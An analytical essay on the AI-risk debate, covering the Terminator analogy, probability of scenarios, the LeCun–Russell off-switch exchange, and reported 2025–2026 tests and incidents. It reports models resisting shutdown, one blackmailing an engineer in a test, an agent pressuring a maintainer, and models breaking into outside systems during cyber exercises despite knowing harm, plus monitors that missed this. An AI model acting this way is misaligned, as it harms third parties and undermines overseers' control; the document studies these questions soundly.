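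The objection about androids, in skluug's words, "has the most legs". A listener who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" will probably picture a metal skeleton with a gun, and may decide that we can stay safe by not building robots. Skluug replies that even in the film most people die in the nuclear war, and that an AI could gain power in other ways.

Piper had told Yglesias that the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison than *The Terminator*, but skluug did not give way on the main point. Philip Morris does resemble a misaligned AI in that it harmed its customers for profit, not out of hatred. But skluug objects that the company did not take over the world. Someone who knew only that comparison would miss the idea of losing control altogether. To skluug, *The Terminator* is literally a story about an AI going rogue, not an analogy.

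### Which rebuttals of the film reach the core risk claim

If skluug is right, a critic who rebuts *The Terminator* may also be rebutting the core risk claim, depending on which part of the film the critic attacks.

| Feature | First two *Terminator* films | Core risk claim | What a successful objection would do to the core risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat and resists being switched off | The system's goals conflict with people's | Serious damage, if it showed that no machine would have such goals |
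| Ability | Skynet is a "new order of intelligence" | The system is more capable than people | Serious damage, if it applied to future AI |
| Switching off | The operators try too late | People fail to stop the system | Serious damage |
| Speed | Skynet wakes after 25 days and decides "in a microsecond" | No particular pace | Damage to the fast versions only |
| Weapons | Skynet controls nuclear missiles | The system has some means of doing harm | Little, unless it ruled out other means |
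| Robots | Androids hunt the survivors | Not required | None |
| Time travel | Skynet sends an assassin into the past | Not required | None |
| A fair fight | Survivors hold out and fight back | Not required | None |

The last four rows include most of what people find funny about the film. The best objection to the robots comes from the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick. In *Domination*, he asks why an AI at war would build mechanical soldiers when it could use something simpler that takes fewer resources, and he calls the assumption that it would build them the "Skynet fallacy". He was responding to a US congressman who had said that the possible harms of AI didn't include "an army of evil robots". Butterick's point makes the film less believable, but it isn't reassuring, because the simpler methods might work better.

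Skynet never does anything very clever in its fight against humanity, and skluug supposes that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. An advocate who expects superintelligence should therefore call the real danger "worse than Terminator". Yudkowsky would agree. He compares people facing a superintelligence to medieval villagers who could study the design for an air conditioner and still not see why it would cool a room.

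Yudkowsky once tried to show that an AI could persuade a person to release it, using what he calls the AI-box experiment. A man on a mailing list had said that he could always refuse to let an AI out of its box. Yudkowsky played the AI in an online chat and promised to pay him $10 if he still refused after a couple of hours. The man gave in. The operator of the list remained unconvinced, took the same bet for $20 and also gave in. Both sides agreed never to reveal what was said. The two games show that people can overestimate their ability to refuse, but because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the same arguments would work on someone guarding a real system.

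This bears on the third row of the table, where critics have a stronger case. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson told Harris that if an AI started making too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. This objection challenges the core risk claim, even though it sounds like a line from the film, so Yudkowsky is right to answer it on the substance. He says an AI cleverer than its guards would not announce its plans while they still had the gun.

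A rebuttal can also be partly relevant. Yglesias discusses a BBC article in which a researcher at Facebook said of the film's scenario, "that's not going to happen". The article argued that AI could play board games and recognise faces but was a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias calls the body a red herring, since a computer can fire a missile without one. He accepts the article's other point, that a program built for a single task is very different from a general intelligence. That point addressed the core risk claim by giving a reason to think the danger was distant, but it has lost most of its force since the break-in at Hugging Face.

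None of this makes the core risk claim more likely to be true. skluug writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, but scriptwriters also tell them because they need a villain. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner offers another explanation for the film's popularity as a comparison: history contains few examples of new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and the public both turn to fiction. They would do that whether or not the fiction was accurate.

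The likeness does limit what advocates can say in reply. Anyone who follows skluug or Yglesias and explains the danger by pointing to Skynet has to defend the plausibility of Skynet's motive, its abilities and its operators' failure to switch it off. If LeCun then says that machines won't resist being switched off, that advocate has to explain why they would, but so does an advocate who never mentions the film.

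## What refuting one scenario shows about the general claim

Ruling out the androids in *The Terminator* does not weaken the core risk claim, but showing that people could always switch an AI system off would weaken it a great deal. Elementary probability explains the difference and gives a rough way to measure it.

### Why detail makes a story less probable

Skynet's war is only one of many ways an AI catastrophe could happen, so the film's story cannot be more probable than the general claim it illustrates. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), whether or not A and B affect each other. Each detail a writer adds to the story lowers its probability or leaves it the same.

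People easily make the mistake of judging a specific scenario more probable than a general one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a version with rating scales, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided it.

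The effect also appears in forecasts. In 1982 some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and others estimated the chance that a Californian earthquake would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by the earthquake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 percent. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that a misreading cannot explain this result, because each group saw only one statement and so nobody could have taken "a break" to mean "a break without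 an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe. The people studied were not judging stories about AI, but a scenario such as *AI 2027*, with its dates and biological weapons, could well seem likelier than the general claim that AI may cause a catastrophe. A reader convinced by the details might then give up the general claim when a critic refutes those details, even though the claim never depended on them.

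Scenarios can still show that an outcome is feasible, and they set a lower bound on the probability of the general claim, which is at least as probable as any one story that falls under it. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps over those that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Advocates think loss of control could come about in many such ways. Yampolskiy lists mistakes in design, training data and safety mechanisms among the possible causes, and complains that some sceptics find a weakness in one pathway and then argue against fear of AI in general.

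The conjunction rule can also count against the advocates. Yampolskiy quotes Shermer's objection that all doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 33 percent chance. Shermer is right about any single scenario. Whether he is right about the general claim depends on which steps fail, because some failures would block only one route to disaster and others would block every route.

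### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a film-like catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 percent and that all other routes to an AI catastrophe have a combined probability of 5 percent. If the routes do not overlap, the total is 5.1 percent.

A critic now proves that the film could not happen. The total falls to about 5.0 percent.

Suppose next that every route, including the film's, depends on a shared premise, for instance that people will fail to switch the system off in time. The premise has a probability of 50 percent. The total is then the probability of the premise multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe if the premise is true:

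0.50 × 0.102 = 0.051, or 5.1 percent

New evidence cuts the probability of the premise to 10 percent and leaves the second number alone:

0.10 × 0.102 = 0.0102, or about 1 percent

| | Film-like route | All other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rebuttal | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Film ruled out | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shared premise cut from 50% to 10% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 1.02% |

Refuting the film's scenario lowered the estimated risk by about one fiftieth, while weakening the premise lowered it by four fifths, even though the critic did not disprove the premise. A rebuttal matters in proportion to how much of the general claim depends on what it refutes. For someone who assigned a probability of 5 percent to the film's scenario and 0.1 percent to all others combined, refuting the film's scenario would remove nearly all of the estimated risk.

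Refuting several scenarios may lower the total probability by more than their combined probabilities. Advocates presumably put forward the scenarios they find most convincing, so if critics kept refuting them, the 5 percent for "all other routes" should shrink too.

Critics would still weaken the general claim most by attacking premises that many scenarios share. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names three open questions on which the risk of extinction depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reassuring answer to any of them would make many scenarios less likely, whether or not they involve robots. Yampolskiy thinks that deliberately malevolent AI is the strongest argument against the sceptics, because nothing could stop a person from designing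 one. That scenario doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, but the malevolent system would still have to overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

### Two errors that stories invite

The first error is to treat fiction as evidence for a danger. Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time he tried to introduce advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They cited the films as if they were history, though few believed they were prophecies. When told about a very clever AI, for example, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

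Yudkowsky distrusts stories mainly because they do not contain probability distributions. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or divide the chances among several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. To show what a story with probabilities would look like, Yudkowsky wrote a scene in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft and is carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent.

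Yudkowsky had made the mistake himself. When someone used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realising that the character did not exist. Vinge's reasons for writing him that way might be some evidence if they reflected a forecast rather than the needs of the plot.

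*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by Bostrom, describes a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. A film about heroes fighting off an army of robots is fun to watch, but one in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning would sell poorly. Anyone who suspects they have this bias should give less credence to the robot war and more to duller disasters. Bostrom thought this correction might even raise the estimate of total risk. However, he offered the bias as a supposition and called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

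The second error is to treat a danger as unreal because fiction depicts it. H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a writer put a sober probability into a story, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. Both errors give fiction too much weight as evidence. Evidence should change a person's estimate of a danger only if it is more or less likely to exist when the danger is real than when it is not. If screenwriters would have invented killer machines whether or not AI was dangerous, *The Terminator* should not change anyone's estimate.

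Refuting a film can also take time away from better questions. Yudkowsky argues in a 2007 essay that a discussion that starts with *The Matrix* turns to who would win the war and leaves out how many kinds of mind people might build and how much the outcome depends on initial choices. Yet he and Soares wrote one of the three parts of their 2025 book as a story about an AI called Sable. By the essay's standard, that story can illustrate their argument but cannot support it.

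### Whether anyone can test the general claim

If a claim survives the refutation of every story told about it, a critic may reasonably ask whether anything could refute it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but theirs is the best form of the "speculation" charge. They ask for a theory backed by evidence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

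Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They think such cases show that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behaviour because companies train chatbots to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

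If seeing blackmail makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory more likely, then by the rules of probability, not seeing it must make the theory less likely, at least slightly. They can argue that each friendly conversation is very weak evidence, because a dangerous system would also have learned to be polite, but they cannot consistently count the blackmail as evidence and give the millions of friendly conversations no weight.

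Barnett and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They write that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts that people would catch such plots, it is testable, and their complaint should be that it failed. Its defenders would reply that a clever system would hide its plans until it could win. That may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with any amount of good behaviour, so the defenders need another test. They could check whether systems behave worse when they have reason to think nobody is watching.

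Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Their website's answer to *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of a person playing against the chess program Stockfish, who cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk praises a similar passage in the book, which observes that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose.

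These examples show that an advocate need not know how a superintelligence would win. But people are confident about Stockfish because they have seen it win thousands of games, and about lotteries because they know how many tickets there are. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that the two sides are opponents, which is part of what the critics dispute.

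Advocates should therefore give their critics pathways specific enough to be proved wrong. This is awkward for them, because the conjunction rule makes a specific pathway less probable than a vague one. *AI 2027* is easy to test because it gives dates, and for the same reason it is almost sure to be wrong in places. The solution is to test the premises instead of the whole story. A defender of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, replying to *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, recommends a report by Joseph Carlsmith that sets out the argument as a series of premises, all of which have to be true. The defender concedes that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

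An advocate could, for example, predict how often more capable systems will evade restrictions to finish a task, and say what result would count against the theory. The break-in at Hugging Face would then be stronger evidence than it is now, when advocates and LeCun can each explain it in their own terms afterward.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* holds Yudkowsky and Soares to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That standard is fair for their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the core risk claim needs much less support. A critic who says that AI will stay under control is also making a prediction and should give reasons for it. Yampolskiy calls people who deny the risks of existing systems "deniers", but he accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence,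 because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

Either side can misuse the burden of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites Richard Gaskins, who found that people in public arguments often reason, "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". An advocate who says that nobody has proved AI safe is arguing this way, and so is a critic who says that nobody has proved it dangerous. In court, the burden of proof determines the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, because the judge has to reach one. A person forming a belief doesn't, and can instead assign the danger a probability, such as 5 percent.

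Governments are more like judges, since doing nothing is also a decision. For them the question is whether a precaution is worth its cost. A simple rule is to adopt it if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *c* the cost of the precaution. Take a precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of losing 100 units (more invented numbers). It is worth adopting if the probability is above 2 percent. In the worked example, ruling out the film leaves the probability at 5.0 percent, so the government should still act. Weakening the shared premise brings it down to about 1 percent, and the government should not.

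The rule doesn't require anyone to believe that the catastrophe will happen. In 2002, Bostrom estimated the probability of all existential risks together at 25 percent or more, but he wrote that even at about 1 percent the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

But precautions can be dangerous too. In the same paper, Bostrom defended being ready to use force, as a last resort, against countries that refused to regulate a lethal form of nanotechnology. A mistaken attack could start a war, a risk that belongs in *c*. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence might come too late, but points out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. If its title is right, nobody can give *p* a trustworthy value.

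The rule is still somewhat useful without an exact number, because it shows how high *p* would have to be to justify a policy. Requiring tests before release might be so small a burden that it would be worthwhile even if *p* were a small fraction of 1 percent. Outlawing much of AI research would be a far greater burden, including any delay to cures and discoveries, so its supporters need to make a stronger case for the danger than supporters of testing do.

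## The disagreement that remains without the films

LeCun posted the *Terminator* article on Facebook when it came out in September 2019, and other researchers argued with him in the comments. A reader later copied out the exchange under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The film hardly came up. Elliot Olds, one of the first to comment, wrote that those most worried about AI expect it to seek power because power and survival help with almost any goal, and that LeCun never seemed to address this. LeCun and Zador then addressed it, mostly in reply to Stuart Russell.

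### The coffee robot

Olds was describing instrumental goals. Russell illustrated them with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. As he had told *Vanity Fair*, the robot "can’t fetch the coffee if it’s dead". In his example, someone may switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

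Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, it is sure to deliver the coffee, but disabling the switch has some cost *c* in time or effort, so its expected reward is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever *c* is less than 0.1. More generally, it pays when

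*p* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *R* is the reward that a shutdown would prevent. In Russell's version pressing the button costs nothing, which is why he could say that any chance of a shutdown, however small, is enough.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best option. People might retaliate, or build robots whose only job was to protect them, and an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Retaliation would raise *c*, so a robot that expected it might well leave people alone. But Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off, and Zador's objection still leaves people without control of the robot.

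### LeCun's brakes

LeCun accepted the logic of the example but thought it irrelevant to any machine people would really build. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

In the coffee example, a brake could be a penalty for disabling the switch. The table shows the robot's expected reward if that penalty is 0.02.

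| Robot's choice | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The penalty reverses the robot's choice, so Russell's example shows only that a machine with a goal will resist shutdown if its designers reward the goal and forget about the switch.

The penalty is hard to write. A penalty of 0.2 would not deter a robot doing a job worth 1,000, because avoiding a 10 percent chance of shutdown would be worth 100. The designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to say what it applies to. A robot that loses points for cutting the wire might talk the person out of pressing the switch instead. If it loses points for anything that makes a shutdown less likely, it will also lose points for doing its job well, since people rarely switch off a robot that is working properly. Richard Mallah, another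 participant, thought there were too many such caveats for anyone to add them all, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before they had got it right.

LeCun also argued that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee always has another cup to deliver, so its interest in survival would remain.

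In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines a more general proof by Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if it stays on will reliably prevent people from switching it off. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the switch. LeCun's penalty makes that assumption false. Thorstad's example is his dog, which would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks.

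Thorstad also finds a gap in the argument from instrumental goals. Staying switched on may help a system achieve one of its goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, and many goals would suffer badly in a global catastrophe. Advocates therefore need to show that a dangerous system would give such goals little or no weight, which is a stronger claim than that survival is usually useful.

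### What LeCun and Russell still disagreed about

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked in the thread why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, and mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

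Facebook chose a bad objective, as Russell would expect, but was able to change it, as LeCun would expect. LeCun then suggested they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to train a system by interacting with it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could not change.

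Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, summarised the argument partway through as a disagreement about whether people can handle misaligned values. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell was not. Neither side adopted that figure. A lot depends on whether such a chance applies once or to every powerful system that anyone builds. If a thousand systems each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be about 37 percent.

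Bengio also raised two problems that good engineering would not solve. Someone might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, and as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun replied that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was climate change, which many people consider an existential threat although nobody designed it.

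Zador conceded more in the comments than in the article. He agreed that aligning AI with human values was important and unsolved, though he still called talk of killer robots a distraction.

Alex Turner, who was then trying to develop a mathematical theory of power-seeking, thought both sides were confused. Turner agreed more often with Russell and Bengio, but thought the article raised one good question: why would people choose an objective for an AI that rewards seeking power? Turner thought the two sides should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, given the system's surroundings and the range of objectives it might have, or how likely training is to produce such behaviour. This criticism is fair. Russell had shown that a machine could have a reason to disable its off switch, and LeCun had shown that designers could remove that reason, but neither had tried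 to estimate how often designers would succeed.

### A machine that understands the request

LeCun's position can be put more strongly than he put it. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, points out how much a machine has to understand before it can carry out an order to fetch coffee. It must know whose coffee to fetch and when, that the coffee shouldn't arrive frozen, and that a photograph of a cup won't do. Programmers can build these answers into a robot that only fetches coffee, but such a robot is hardly a threat to humanity. A general assistant, which might next be asked to look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, must work them out for itself. It would be odd if it got all of them right and then concluded that killing someone on the way was fine. So a generally intelligent machine might have some safeguards without anyone adding them.

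As with Pinker's dam, though, a machine could understand the request and still pursue something else. A commenter imagined a machine whose real objective was to satisfy as many requests as possible, so it bred a new race of beings who constantly asked for easy things.

In 2019 nobody could test either view. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents now work for hours or days without supervision, and they are much more like the general assistant than like Russell's robot.

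### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of whether models resist shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

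How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, though only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more then, so the original result looks more like an effort to finish the maths.

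Thorstad also objects to treating the study as evidence of existential risk because nothing serious was at stake, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance after the instructions came from one model. The last objection is the weakest, because the three models that resisted most were also the most capable, and the core risk claim is about even more capable systems.

In another well-known test, in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 something closer to a motive. The model read fictional emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. But as Fortune (2025) reported, the testers had left it only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. Anthropic said that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any.

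Critics can fairly object that the test scenario is contrived and that a model might treat it as fiction. But The Jerusalem Post reported that models in tests of this kind behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real. However, later incidents showed that a model's conclusions about its situation don't always reliably predict its behavior.

At least one AI agent has tried something similar outside a laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Anthropic calls the case "a real-world warning sign". The agent used coercion to get its code accepted, not to defend itself against shutdown.

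### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence about harm without malice comes from real intrusions. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises incorrectly, so the models could reach the internet. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

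The models went wrong in different ways:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating in its written reasoning that everything was simulated.
- **An unreleased research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided wrongly that it was a replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped. In most reruns, it carried on.
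- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the exercises with different evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing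 and that its conduct was reckless.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they were doing. It is assessing its own products, and has given METR, an independent research organisation, access to the transcripts for a separate investigation. But the finding fits the details, since every action Anthropic describes helped a model complete the exercise, much as Russell's robot disables its off switch so that it can complete its task.

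Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no harm resulted.

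Researchers at the institute then replayed the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Starting from the same edited notes, they let the model continue the exercise in some runs and questioned it about the maintainer in others. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when questioned that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run where it carried on with the exercise. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

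This counts against the idea that understanding brings safeguards with it. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer when questioned, but it still attacked while working on the exercise, where it had the same information. It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Every clearly bad reason the researchers found supported carrying on. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, they said an attack would do harm; Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception.

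### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 varied simulations of cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
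| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. If the improvement is real, it supports LeCun, who expected developers to correct bad behaviour as it appeared. OpenAI's models got worse, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0 percent mostly because the attack was too difficult for it, so its result is less reassuring than it looks, since a more capable model would find the same attack easier.

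The researchers could not tell how much of Anthropic's improvement was real. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result may look worse than it should. In 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

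The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. In the British simulations, the two newer models almost never attacked. Anthropic thinks such actions are unlikely in ordinary use, but neither set of simulations measures how often they would occur there.

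### How well the brakes have worked

Several of the safeguards that LeCun proposed in 2019 now exist, so people can see how they perform. Anthropic says containment would have been enough to prevent the four break-ins it assessed, and LeCun said the same about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked three of the four break-ins. The testers had switched such filters off, as is normal in these exercises, and then connected the models to the internet by mistake. LeCun can argue from this that the safeguards work, while Bengio can reply that people sometimes forget to use them.

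LeCun had also suggested using a second machine to guard against the first, which he said would "win every time" if the two had similar computing power. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

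His most confident prediction was that people would find it much easier to correct machines than each other, because they can change a machine's objective directly. Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail suggest that correcting machines is harder than he thought. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

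The evidence is strongest that a machine can break into a stranger's computer without hating anyone or wanting power, and LeCun's and Pinker's arguments about motive don't rule that out. That is still a long way from human extinction. Each model was working on a single exercise, none set out to escape human control, and Anthropic found none trying to evade oversight. They did real damage when badly supervised, but a system that threatened humanity would also have to defeat people who had noticed and were trying to stop it, and none of these incidents tests whether AI could do that.

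### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes a good deal about machines turning on their makers. A model trained on stories about HAL might behave like HAL when someone threatens to switch it off, so fiction could help cause the behaviour that critics dismiss as unreal.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of this idea. They trained small language models from scratch on nearly identical text, varying only the material about AI. They then asked the models thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation. Each question had one acceptable answer and one that favoured something like self-preservation or deceit. The table shows how often the models chose the bad answer. The extra documents about AI covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the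 second.

| Training text | Questions like the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model predicts an AI will behave. Adding examples of good AI behavior had a much larger effect than adding examples of bad behavior, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of bad examples. The extra bad examples made no difference on the second set of questions. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the good examples was still the best of the four.

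The study doesn't isolate the effect of films and novels, because its filter removed general discussion of AI, including serious warnings, along with characters such as HAL. People who warn about AI might therefore be contributing to the problem they describe, but the extra bad examples had a small and inconsistent effect, so this is a weak reason for those people to keep quiet. The models were also far behind the best current ones, and they were choosing between two answers, which is very different from acting over many hours.

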